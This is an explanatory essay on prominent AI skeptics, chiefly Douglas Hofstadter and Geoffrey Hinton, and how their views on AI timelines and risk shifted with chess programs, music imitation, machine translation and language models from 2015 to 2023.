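# AI Skeptics Who Changed Their Minds After Advances in Language Models

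## What the skeptics doubted and what a change of mind can mean

In the first half of 2023, several well-known researchers who had long thought human-level artificial intelligence was remote said publicly that they had been wrong. Geoffrey Hinton had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said, as quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. His new guess, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, was 5 to 20 years. In Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Douglas Hofstadter recalled expecting that machines would need hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. He said that part of him now expected humanity to be eclipsed in five years, and part of him in twenty. Both men had thought about minds and machines for decades. Language models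 prompted both men to reconsider, but a fluent one, GPT-3, had existed since 2020. So why did they change their minds in 2023, and about what?

Four people matter most here. Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from lifeless parts. Hinton spent his career developing neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, and left Google in 2023 to talk freely about their dangers. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, known for his quantum computing research and widely read blog.

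### Language models, 2020 to 2026

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, the network processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further on human judgments of its answers so that it replies to questions rather than just continuing the text.

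A network that can work out the answer to an exam question will predict the next line of the exam better than one that can't, and with enough text and computing power a good deal of this ability appears, even though the training method doesn't target subjects like law or chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes testing the model on exams written for people, without training it specifically for them. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. The extra training on human judgments seems to have contributed little to this, since the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exams without it. Skeptics could still point to weak results, as GPT-4 ranked below 95% of competitors on the programming site Codeforces and scored two out of five in English literature.

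Four systems recur in what follows. OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion, in April 2022, but few people outside the company could try it for almost a year. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its technology that anyone could use for free. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) reports that it had a million users within five days and about 100 million a month by January. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. By late 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6, ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, and GPT-5.2, an intermediate model, had solved an open problem in statistical learning theory.

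### The date, the danger and the case for acting now

The term "AI skeptic" covers people who doubt different things. Capability skeptics doubt that AI will soon match or exceed human abilities. Their doubt is about timelines, which are people's estimates of when human-level or superhuman AI will arrive. Risk skeptics reject the claim that we may lose control of machines that outthink us, and believe that advanced AI would not endanger humanity even if somebody built it. Others doubt that the issue deserves money, research or laws today.

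The conditional contains no date, so a person can accept it for decades and sleep perfectly well. Take an invented physicist, Marta. In 2015 she thinks that if machines come to outthink people, there is a 30% chance that people lose control of them. She also gives such machines only a 2% chance of arriving within thirty years. Her estimate that people will lose control to machines built in that period is therefore

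0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006,

or about one in 170. In 2023 she spends a week with GPT-4 and raises the chance of arrival within thirty years to 50%. The sum becomes

0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15,

which is 25 times higher. Marta is now alarmed, and reasonably so given her numbers. Yet her 30% has not moved. If a colleague asked what GPT-4 had taught her about whether people can control something cleverer than they are, she would have to answer that it had taught her very little. A risk skeptic, with a figure near zero in place of her 30%, could make the same jump on the date and stay calm.

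Hofstadter's account is close to Marta's. He told Kim that he had never seen a reason why computers could not rival human intelligence in principle, but the goal had seemed so far off that "I wasn't worried about it." However, he could imagine a handover to machines being acceptable if it took hundreds of years, and he was terrified that it seemed to be happening in a few. For him the speed of the change was part of the danger, so a new date could change the conditional as well.

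The other two beliefs do not by themselves justify acting now, as an argument from before the advances in language models shows. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the problem was too remote to think about productively. Bostrom replied, in effect, that remoteness was no excuse, because learning to control a superintelligent machine might take longer than learning to build one. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued against waiting because breakthroughs can come suddenly, even when they seem far off. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, annoyed by the remark, thought of the nuclear chain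 reaction.

There is survey evidence that researchers held these beliefs separately. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run result, such as human extinction, was 5%. When shown one of Russell's arguments about the risk from highly advanced AI, 70% agreed that it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% said that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% of them thought the problem was at least moderately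 important but that other work was more valuable at the time.

An existential risk, a concept Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. People who discuss AI often summarize their views with a "p(doom)", an informal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These numbers are hard to interpret because speakers define the term differently. Some count only extinction. Some assume that superhuman AI gets built, while others include the chance that it never does, or doesn't in their lifetime. If Marta regards losing control as a catastrophe, she could truthfully quote 30% assuming superhuman AI gets built, or 15% including the chance that it doesn't.

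### Expert opinion around 2015

Long timelines such as Hofstadter's "hundreds of years" were ordinary at the time, though they can look obtuse from late 2026. After early promises failed, AI researchers had largely given up on building a whole mind and divided the work into narrower jobs such as vision and speech. In 2006, the organizers of a conference marking fifty years since the field's founding meeting at Dartmouth College asked participants when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never.

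Khatchadourian described two meetings that show how far the mood shifted. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who became president-elect of the main professional association for AI in 2007, brought researchers together at Asilomar in California to consider AI's long-term consequences. Most doubted the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself until it far surpasses its makers. Bart Selman, who helped run the panel on the subject, summed up the attitude as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." David McAllester, who chaired the panel, was less comfortable and did not want to claim 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years. From about 2010, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on masses of data, broke record after record in recognizing speech and images. In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark hosted a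 second meeting, in Puerto Rico, which produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Many prominent people signed it.

People could sign such a letter without expecting AI soon. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that talking about these things was ridiculous because "A.I. is eons away." Etzioni said that nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Another leading researcher compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hinton expected it "no sooner than 2070".

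Respondents to the best-known poll of the period gave earlier dates than those quotations suggest. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be an even chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median answer was 2040 overall and 2050 among the 29 respondents drawn from the hundred most-cited AI authors. The New Yorker printed 2050 as the figure for the whole poll. Respondents also gave, on average, a 31% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad, so not everyone was skeptical of the risk. The most-cited authors put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8%, compared with 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI.

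These numbers are less reliable than their precision implies. Only 31% of the people invited replied, and the largest group of respondents, 72 of 170, came from the general AI conferences, whose participants were committed to building such machines. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of the field, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed a sample of non-respondents to answer and found no sign that they expected later dates, but only three people answered.

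In the larger 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, forecasts also depended on how the question was phrased. Respondents gave even odds that machines would beat workers at every task within 45 years. For those asked when all human occupations would be fully automatable, a logically similar question, the figure was 122 years. People who had thought the matter through would not give such different answers to nearly the same question. Forecasts varied with background too, as respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to beat workers at every task in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Timelines in 2015 were often loosely held impressions, which can change a lot without much new evidence.

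The researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks were fairly accurate for a while. They expected that by about 2026 AI could write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. In 2023, GPT-4 got the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a college-level exam taken in American high schools, which was early but not shockingly so. The same survey's forecast that AI would need 43 years to routinely prove publishable mathematical theorems has turned out much worse. The models of 2022 and 2023 were therefore somewhat ahead of what a typical machine learning researcher expected, and far ahead of what someone who thought such abilities were centuries away expected.

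### Stated conditions and reversals

Etzioni did not rule out being wrong. "I am a scientist," he said. "Show me the evidence." That is a fair demand, but it doesn't specify what evidence would count. Some skeptics named in advance a result that would show real intelligence or justify concern. Such a stated condition is useful because other people can check whether it has been met.

Doing a task that a skeptic thought was decades away does not always settle whether a machine understands, as Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, found out early. In October 2014 he said that describing the content of an image was one of the most intellectually challenging things a machine could do, and predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research. About a month later Google announced a network that captioned photographs with lines like "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". When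 Khatchadourian asked him about it, Poggio said the network was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He then conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked how one could decide.

In responding this way, Poggio may have legitimately learned from the experiment that the task didn't require the understanding he had assumed it did, or he may have changed his standard to avoid conceding that a machine had met it. We can't tell which from this episode alone. The same problem arises with every skeptic whose condition a machine later met, and whether such conditions were sincere needs a separate test.

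A reversal is a public statement that one's earlier view of AI's prospects or dangers was wrong. Poggio's half-concession falls short of that. Hinton's "I have suddenly switched my views", quoted in Smithsonian magazine, clearly qualifies. His reversal is about capability, since the rest of his sentence concerns whether these systems will be more intelligent than people. Bengio's case seems less clear. He told WNYC Studios that the rise in the abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been unexpected, but O'Brien (2023) pointed out in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that he had also been warning for years about nearer harms such as automated weapons and lost jobs.

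Because the definition relies on what people say in public, it can misdate when they changed their minds. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), the online post that brought his June 2023 interview to wider notice, Hofstadter had been voicing similar worries in private since at least 2014, but many readers took the interview as a sudden conversion.

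## Hofstadter's markers of machine intelligence, 1979 to 2018

Hofstadter never held that machines could not think. He regarded the brain as a very complicated machine, and in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic, he dismissed as "facile nonsense" the view that silicon is the wrong material to support meaning. He thought AI was far off because of what he believed the brain was doing, and nearly all his guesses about chess, music and translation follow from that belief.

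### Loops, analogies and fluid concepts

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a mathematical system can contain statements about itself. He did this by giving every formula a code number, so that a formula about numbers can also be about formulas. According to *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, James Somers's 2013 profile for The Atlantic, the young Hofstadter decided that consciousness arises from the same kind of "level-crossing feedback loop". He began explaining this in a letter to a friend, decided after 30 handwritten pages not to send it, and seven years later had finished the 777-page *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

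Roughly, Hofstadter's idea is that a single neuron firing means nothing, but large patterns of firing stand for things like dogs or debts, and one of these patterns stands for the person whose brain it is. That pattern affects what the neurons do next, which changes the pattern in turn. For Hofstadter, this loop is what we call "I". The loop matters for AI because a system that represents its own activity can step back from it. Someone working on a puzzle can notice that it is tedious or has no solution, and stop. Hofstadter called this the ability to "jump out of the system" and thought real intelligence required it, at least roughly to the extent that people have it.

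He also gave analogy a central place. When a friend describes losing a passport, you might say that the same thing happened to you, even though you lost a wallet in another country ten years ago. You have found a pattern that the two events share and ignored everything else. Hofstadter thought that people do this constantly, for example when they name each new scandal after Watergate, and that they can do it only because their concepts are fluid and stretch to fit new cases.

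Hofstadter and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell built Copycat, a program that tried to make analogies between strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should iijjkk change to? Replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet gives iijjkl, but most people prefer iijjll because they stretch "letter" to mean "pair of letters". It is very hard to specify in advance when a concept should stretch and how far, even in a toy world of 26 letters. Anyone who thinks that minds stretch concepts this way in every part of life, and that a thinking program would have to do the same, would not expect such a program soon.

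Hofstadter expected genuine AI only when something as complex as a brain, with roughly the same abstract organization, existed in new hardware. In the 1970s the goal seemed "one hundred Nobel prizes away", in the words of the mathematician Jack Schwartz, whom Mitchell quotes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Hofstadter told her that the "enemy" in those days was people like the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, who said the goal was impossible.

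If intelligence comes as a package like this, a program that has only part of it should be unable to do some tasks. Hofstadter said which tasks he thought those were.

### Chess

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* contains ten "Questions and Speculations" about AI, which Hofstadter offered as personal opinions that might change as the field developed. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered "No." He thought some programs might be able to beat anyone, but "they will not be exclusively chess players." They would be "programs of general intelligence", "just as temperamental as people", and might turn down a game because they were "bored with chess" and would rather talk about poetry.

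This was a reasonable guess for the time. In the mid-1970s the best programs played like good amateurs. Hofstadter had made friends with Eliot Hearst, a strong chess player and psychology professor who had studied how human experts choose their moves. Experiments showed that experts recognize the kind of position on the board and the kind of strategy it calls for, whereas programs searched through possible continuations. Hearst argued that programs would never reach the top level of play without the human ability to see such abstract patterns. According to Mitchell, Hofstadter found this persuasive.

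To choose a move, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, generated the opponent's possible replies to each legal move, then its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It scored the final positions with a formula and played the move that led to the best score. A typical chess position allows around 35 moves, so looking six steps ahead without shortcuts means examining about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, positions. At 200 million positions a second, the speed Time reported for the 1997 machine, this takes about nine seconds. Kasparov could evaluate only a few dozen positions before he had to decide, according to an extract from Somers's profile that The Dish published as *An Architect of A.I* (2013).

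Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue had won a match. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2, as Horgan recounts in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. About a week later, a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quoted Hofstadter as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," and that he now realized it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings." Kasparov lost the May 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5, the first match defeat of his career, according to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*.

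Others drew different conclusions from the same games. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, told the Times that he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he first glimpsed artificial intelligence when the machine offered him a pawn in the first game of their 1996 match, a move he called "wonderful and extremely human". McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that after the first match he had told his AI students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. He also noted that many people were now rushing to say that the machine wasn't intelligent and that its win had no bearing on AI.

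In *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye*, an essay printed in a 2002 collection, Hofstadter wrote that Deep Blue had shown chess to be more mechanical than we had realized, as earlier computers had done for calculating the digits of π. He did not feel that either result threatened human dignity. More than a decade later he was still asking Somers "so what?", because Deep Blue's victory revealed nothing about how Kasparov, or anyone else, understands a chessboard.

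Hofstadter had claimed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue could beat everyone and plainly had none. Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate is. Hofstadter's claim was therefore false, and I think it was fair to conclude that top-level chess does not need general intelligence. Deep Blue's success was not much evidence that general intelligence was close.

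It was, however, evidence about Hofstadter's judgment. He had wrongly concluded that a task people do by thinking could only be done by thinking. His other markers rested on the same reasoning, so he had grounds for trusting them less.

Writing between the two matches, Davis tried to defend the deeper claim. He argued that Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them, which was the ability to move between levels that Hofstadter's book was about. A year later this example no longer worked. Davis had allowed for that, saying that even if a later program beat every human, a reasoner who can abstract would still be immeasurably more creative and adaptive than one who can't. That may well be true, but it is much harder to check than a chess result.

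### Music

In the same February 1996 interview, Hofstadter shifted his marker of machine intelligence from chess to the arts. He said chess was cerebral but lacked the deep emotional qualities of music, such as resignation and joy, and he grouped poetry and literature with music. If a computer created any of these at an artistic level, he said, "I would feel this is a terrible thing." He already had reason to worry, having come across a computer's imitation of Chopin the previous spring.

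In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that music programs would produce no new kinds of beauty "for a long time". He wrote that to think a cheap, mass-produced music box could bring forth the pieces Chopin or Bach might have written had they lived longer was "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit." He later told Mitchell that he would have staked his life on this.

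The program that unsettled Hofstadter was Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), written by David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In the early 1980s, Cope had a commission for an opera and severe composer's block. According to the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, he put off the opera by writing a program that would compose in his own style, so that he could object to what it produced and do something better. He had it working by 1987 (UC Santa Cruz, 1996), and it was soon imitating other composers.

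In *Sounds Like Bach*, an essay about EMI, Hofstadter summarizes the program's method as two steps, "chop up" and "reassemble". The program cuts a set of pieces by one composer into fragments and joins them in a new order. Most orders would sound like nonsense, so Cope imposed two constraints. The first is local and requires each voice to flow from fragment to fragment as voices do in the originals. For example, if the melody has just climbed to an E over a held C in the bass, the program looks for a fragment that continues from there as the composer's own music does. The second applies to the whole piece and places fragments in positions similar to their original ones, so that closing material ends up near a close. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece must both fit its neighbors and make sense in the picture. He thought that either constraint alone might not achieve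 much, but that together they were powerful. His summary omits many details that Cope had spent years on.

None of this sounded new or promising to him, and he says he would have paid EMI little or no attention if he had only read about how it worked. But Cope's book contained an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin, and Hofstadter had known all fifty or sixty of Chopin's mazurkas for most of his life. He played it several times at the piano. It had small glitches, but it seemed slightly nostalgic and a bit Polish, and it didn't seem plagiarized. He says he was "truly shaken". A program that had never heard a note or had a feeling had produced music that seemed to him to express something.

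For the next few months he lectured on EMI around the United States and Canada and tested his audiences. He played them a few short two-voice pieces, told them that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked them to vote. Usually about two thirds recognized the real Bach, compared with the roughly half expected from guessing. The third who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. In the autumn of 1997 he organized five public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. *Musical Composition Part 4* reports that one of them included a two-hour concert of unlabelled pieces by EMI and by famous composers, again with a vote.

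The result that people remember comes from the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?* dates it to 1999. A pianist played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and nearly all of the composition and theory faculty took EMI's for the real one. Kala Pierson, a student who had made the same mistake, wrote to Hofstadter that there was "a collective gasp" when he told the audience the answer. But this was one vote on one pair of pieces, and the Chopin was little known. A listener might reasonably prefer a good imitation to a minor original. The Bach votes come from many audiences and are probably a better guide to how EMI usually did, which was well but not perfectly.

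Hofstadter considered the possibility that EMI captured only the surface of a style. A program could pick up a composer's habits but miss the essence, and listeners who respond to the habits would still say it sounds like Bach. But he wasn't sure that anyone can separate the surface of a piece from its depths, or that the two differ at all. He also expected EMI and its successors to improve.

Hofstadter had concluded that chess was more mechanical than people had thought, an idea that troubles few people other than chess players. He could not respond to music the same way. In his gloomier moods, he thought that perhaps Chopin was a lot shallower than he had believed, or all music was, or the human mind was. He had always taken music as a direct message from one soul to another. If a program that chopped up and reassembled music could send the same message, he would have to reconsider why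 Chopin had moved him all his life. The worst possibility was that the human mind was shallower, because that would mean a handful of chips could bypass the brain's 100 billion neurons.

Hofstadter was troubled by the idea that music might come from mechanisms "thousands if not millions of times simpler" than the ones that give rise to a soul. He said the idea of being a machine did not trouble him, since he had long believed it. His fear reflected his theory of mind, because he had said that nothing much simpler than a brain could do what the brain does, and EMI was far simpler.

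Hardly anyone else minded, and Hofstadter found his audiences' calm more surprising than almost anything else about the lectures. Pierson described the feeling in the Eastman hall as "delighted horror". Cope eventually retired EMI, according to *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer* in Pacific Standard. In 2009 Hofstadter published what looks like a joke about what might come next. *Essay in the Style of Douglas Hofstadter*, in AI Magazine, is presented as the output of a friend's program, "EWI", said to have recombined the style of two of Hofstadter's books into some 25 new articles, but the journal lists Hofstadter as the author.

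### Translation

In the 2018 essay, Hofstadter considered whether Google Translate understood anything. The program had recently moved to deep learning and seemed to use words well. Hofstadter was an experienced translator who had spent a year translating Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, a Russian novel in verse, into English verse.

One of Hofstadter's tests was a short remark about a couple who own two of everything, including cars, towels and libraries ("his library and hers"). In English, "his" and "her" show the owner's sex, but the French possessive agrees with the gender of the thing owned. "Voiture" (car) is feminine, so the program translated both "his car" and "her car" as "sa voiture", which lost the distinction between the owners. It made the same mistake with the towels. For the libraries it wrote "sa bibliothèque et les siennes", where "les siennes" is plural, as if one of the two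 people owned several. Hofstadter guessed that the "s" at the end of "hers" caused this error. A human translator would see at once that the contrast between the two owners is the point of the remark and would preserve it, perhaps by writing "sa voiture à lui" and "sa voiture à elle".

Hofstadter concluded that the program processed strings of letters without knowing anything about couples, houses or rivalry, or even that words stand for things. He says that when he translates, he first lets the text call up a "halo" of scenes and memories, and only then looks for words in the other language. A friend had asked him whether a database a million or a billion times larger would fix the problem. He thought it would not, because "understanding involves having ideas", and the statistics inside a neural network "merely relate words to other words, not to ideas." He thought people who disagreed were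 falling for the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by shuffling phrases and made many users feel deeply understood.

Few critics disputed that the translations were bad. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*, a February 2018 blog post that found Hofstadter badly wrong on other points, agreed that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators. Victor Mair, a Sinologist, replied in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) that nobody in their right mind would expect it to, and that the program was useful for getting the gist of a text. Mair also translated a Chinese passage that Hofstadter had used, in which the program had turned an imperial court title into "South study walking". Hofstadter, who had needed hours for the passage, wrote "South Study special aide". Mair, who had a dictionary of imperial offices to check, wrote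 "the emperor's literary aide".

A more serious objection came from a commenter under Mair's post, a doctoral student working on language processing. Hofstadter had said that nobody was trying to represent anything beyond words and phrases. The student said this was untrue, because Google's researchers had designed the new system with the meaning of full sentences in mind, and added that Hofstadter's confident explanations of particular errors could only be guesswork. I find this convincing. The French example shows that the program failed to keep the contrast between two owners, but it doesn't show why, or that the same kind of network would keep failing with far more text and computing power. That last claim mattered most, and the developers of language models were about to test it.

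Hofstadter also said what would change his mind. When a translation engine produced an artistic verse novel in English, in "precise rhyming iambic tetrameter" and with wit and pathos, he would know it was time to "tip my hat and bow out." He had done roughly this himself in translating *Onegin*, which very few people could do.

Hofstadter forecast that machines would translate such things well only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which he said was "extremely far away". He added that this, at least, was what he "fervently hopes". New Savanna's *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) remarked on that sentence, which is odd because it mixes a forecast with a hope. Elsewhere in the essay, in a passage that another reader quoted under Mair's post, Hofstadter wrote that the idea of machines replacing human translators "frightens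 and revolts me", and that it would leave him with permanent sadness. The essay therefore expresses more worry than its title suggests, though readers could easily have concluded that he did not foresee such a change at all.

### The Google meeting of May 2014

Four years earlier, Hofstadter had told Google's own engineers something quite different. In May 2014 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had recently left Microsoft to help lead Google's work on machine intelligence, invited him to talk with about 20 of the company's AI researchers. Several said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them into the field. Speaking about AI research at Google and in general, Hofstadter told them, "I am terrified. Terrified." Mitchell was also there, and her book opens with an account of the meeting.

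He told them that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, and that the rapid progress of chess programs in the 1980s and 1990s had first made him doubt that AI was far off. This seems slightly at odds with the "so what?" he had offered Somers not long before. He described EMI and the Eastman vote, and said that EMI best exemplified his fears about AI. Then he turned to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor hired by Google, who predicted a "Singularity" in which self-improving AI would quickly surpass human intelligence. Hofstadter strongly doubted the premise, but he couldn't dismiss it: "maybe their timescale is off, but maybe they're right." If so, people would be "relics", and he did not want that to happen in his children's lifetime. It baffled him that people were rushing ahead "blindly and deliriously".

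Mitchell writes that the engineers looked mystified, even embarrassed. None of this frightened them, and several expected human-level AI within about 30 years. Mitchell did not expect it within a hundred years, but she was also confused, so she interviewed Hofstadter afterwards. Her quotations come from that interview, though she says they accurately convey what he told the room.

She concluded that he mainly feared that intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce, and that what he valued most in people would prove to be a "bag of tricks". In her view, he was less afraid of machines becoming too clever or too malicious. If a small chip could trivialize minds like Chopin's or Bach's, he told her, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about."

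Mitchell's reading fits what Hofstadter had been saying for years. In an earlier interview, quoted in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, he said that AI's slow progress did not disappoint him, and that quick success would have made him fear that "our minds and souls were not deep." In 2008, as Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* reported, he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid" and thought that Kurzweil's future would "spell the end of human life". He may have meant extinction, or the end of life in any form he would recognize as human. His calling a world with AI "too alien for me" suggests the second reading, as does the word "relics". He did worry that people would be surpassed, and soon, but he gave no account of machines seizing power or killing anyone. Asking him for a p(doom) in 2014 would not have addressed his main worry.

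He had also organized public symposia on superintelligent machines, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and had made clear in his essays on EMI that he dreaded success in AI. He told the engineers that he was no longer sure such success was far away, a doubt he had mostly kept out of his published essays. Mitchell's book came out in 2019, so people who read the translation essay in 2018 could not have learned about the meeting from it.

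The two statements do not flatly contradict each other. In 2018 Hofstadter called Google Translate an attempt to make "an end run around human intelligence", and he could cite its mistranslation of a passage about towels as evidence that the attempt had failed. Deep Blue's end run had succeeded, and EMI's had come close enough to upset him. He had always feared that one would succeed at something that mattered. Each bad translation therefore reassured him as well as giving him grounds to criticize Google, which may be why he collected them so carefully and later looked for the same kind of failure in GPT-3.

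## Hinton, 2015 to May 2023

Unlike Hofstadter, who distrusted neural networks and collected their mistakes, Geoffrey Hinton badly wanted them to work. He had believed in them since 1972, when he was a graduate student and few other researchers did. Even so, in 2015 he thought human-level AI was more than half a century away.

### The Royal Society, 2015

That year Hinton gave the keynote at a Royal Society conference in London where Bostrom also spoke. At the end of the day, Khatchadourian came across the two men talking. Hinton had just given his estimate of 2070 at the earliest, and he added that he was "in the camp that is hopeless." He seems to have meant the first of two camps that Bostrom had complained about earlier, one that thought controlling AI was probably hopeless and one that thought the problem would solve itself. Bostrom objected that both had an excuse for doing nothing.

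Hinton expected political systems to use AI "to terrorize people", and believed that agencies like the NSA were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing what Robert Oppenheimer had said about the atomic bomb.

Khatchadourian then asked whether anyone could control such an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He saw no "good track record of less intelligent things controlling" more intelligent ones, except that a baby can control its mother, which he attributed to biological hardwiring.

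In May 2023 Hinton told the British magazine The Spectator, "I'd always kind of ignored the existential threat," and said he now saw "a significant chance" that AI would wipe out humanity (Lazarus 2023, *The godfather of AI*). He defended this view with the same point he had made in 2015, including the same exception of a mother and her baby, though on their own the quotes sound like a risk skeptic's conversion. He added that a mother can't stand her baby's crying, and that the two are much closer in intelligence than people and future machines will be.

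So Hinton's view of what would happen if machines became much cleverer than people hardly changed. He had believed for years that people would probably not control them, but had paid little attention to this because such machines seemed so far off. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, reports that in the 1980s Hinton saw *The Terminator*, in which a neural network tries to destroy humanity, and was pleased that the film made the technology look promising. He thought his project might succeed a century later, after his death. As he told Lazarus, until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, while the risks "were a long way off and not certain."

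This makes Hinton a clearer example than Hofstadter of the pattern in the invented case of Marta, whose alarm came entirely from a new date. But Hinton's earlier date depended on his belief that brains were better, which he said he had held for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on neural networks. If the brain is the best learning machine and computers are poor imitations of it, then computers won't match people until we understand the brain. In early 2023, he stopped believing that brains were better.

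### The estimates

In an interview published by CBS News on 25 March 2023, Hinton said that "until quite recently" he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Asked whether five years was a silly estimate, he said he wouldn't completely rule it out, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way." Asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable".

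Hinton gave the other version of his old estimate, 30 to 50 years or more, to Cade Metz of the New York Times at the end of April. He told Lazarus, whose interview appeared on 6 May, "maybe 20 years, maybe five years", and gave another interviewer that month the estimate of five to 20 years.

Hinton's two recollections of his old estimate differ slightly, but both are consistent with what he said in 2015. The year 2070 was 55 years away in 2015 and 47 years away in 2023, so he may not have shortened his timeline until shortly before these interviews. Most of the change had happened by late March, and he became only a little more specific afterwards.

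When Lazarus pressed him for the chance of catastrophe, Hinton first said he didn't want to give a figure. He then offered what he called a "very sloppy" version of Pascal, in which someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little of what is going on should say 50%. By that rule, someone equally ignorant about three outcomes (extinction, loss of control without extinction, and neither) should put extinction at one third. The 50% reflects how little he thought anyone knew, and is not a forecast comparable to his five to 20 years.

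### The whale joke

For years, Hinton told people that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke is funny. He later called this "a kind of litmus test", which makes it a stated condition, but we know of it only from what he recalled after a machine had met it.

The machine was PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that it could explain "novel jokes not found on the web". In their example, Google has hired an eloquent whale for the team behind its TPUs, the company's AI chips, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. Google's researchers gave PaLM two other jokes with explanations, then asked it to explain this one. The punch line is that a group of TPUs and a group of whales are both called a pod (Tech Brew, 2022). PaLM explained both meanings and said that the joke lies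 in pretending that the whale talks between groups of chips.

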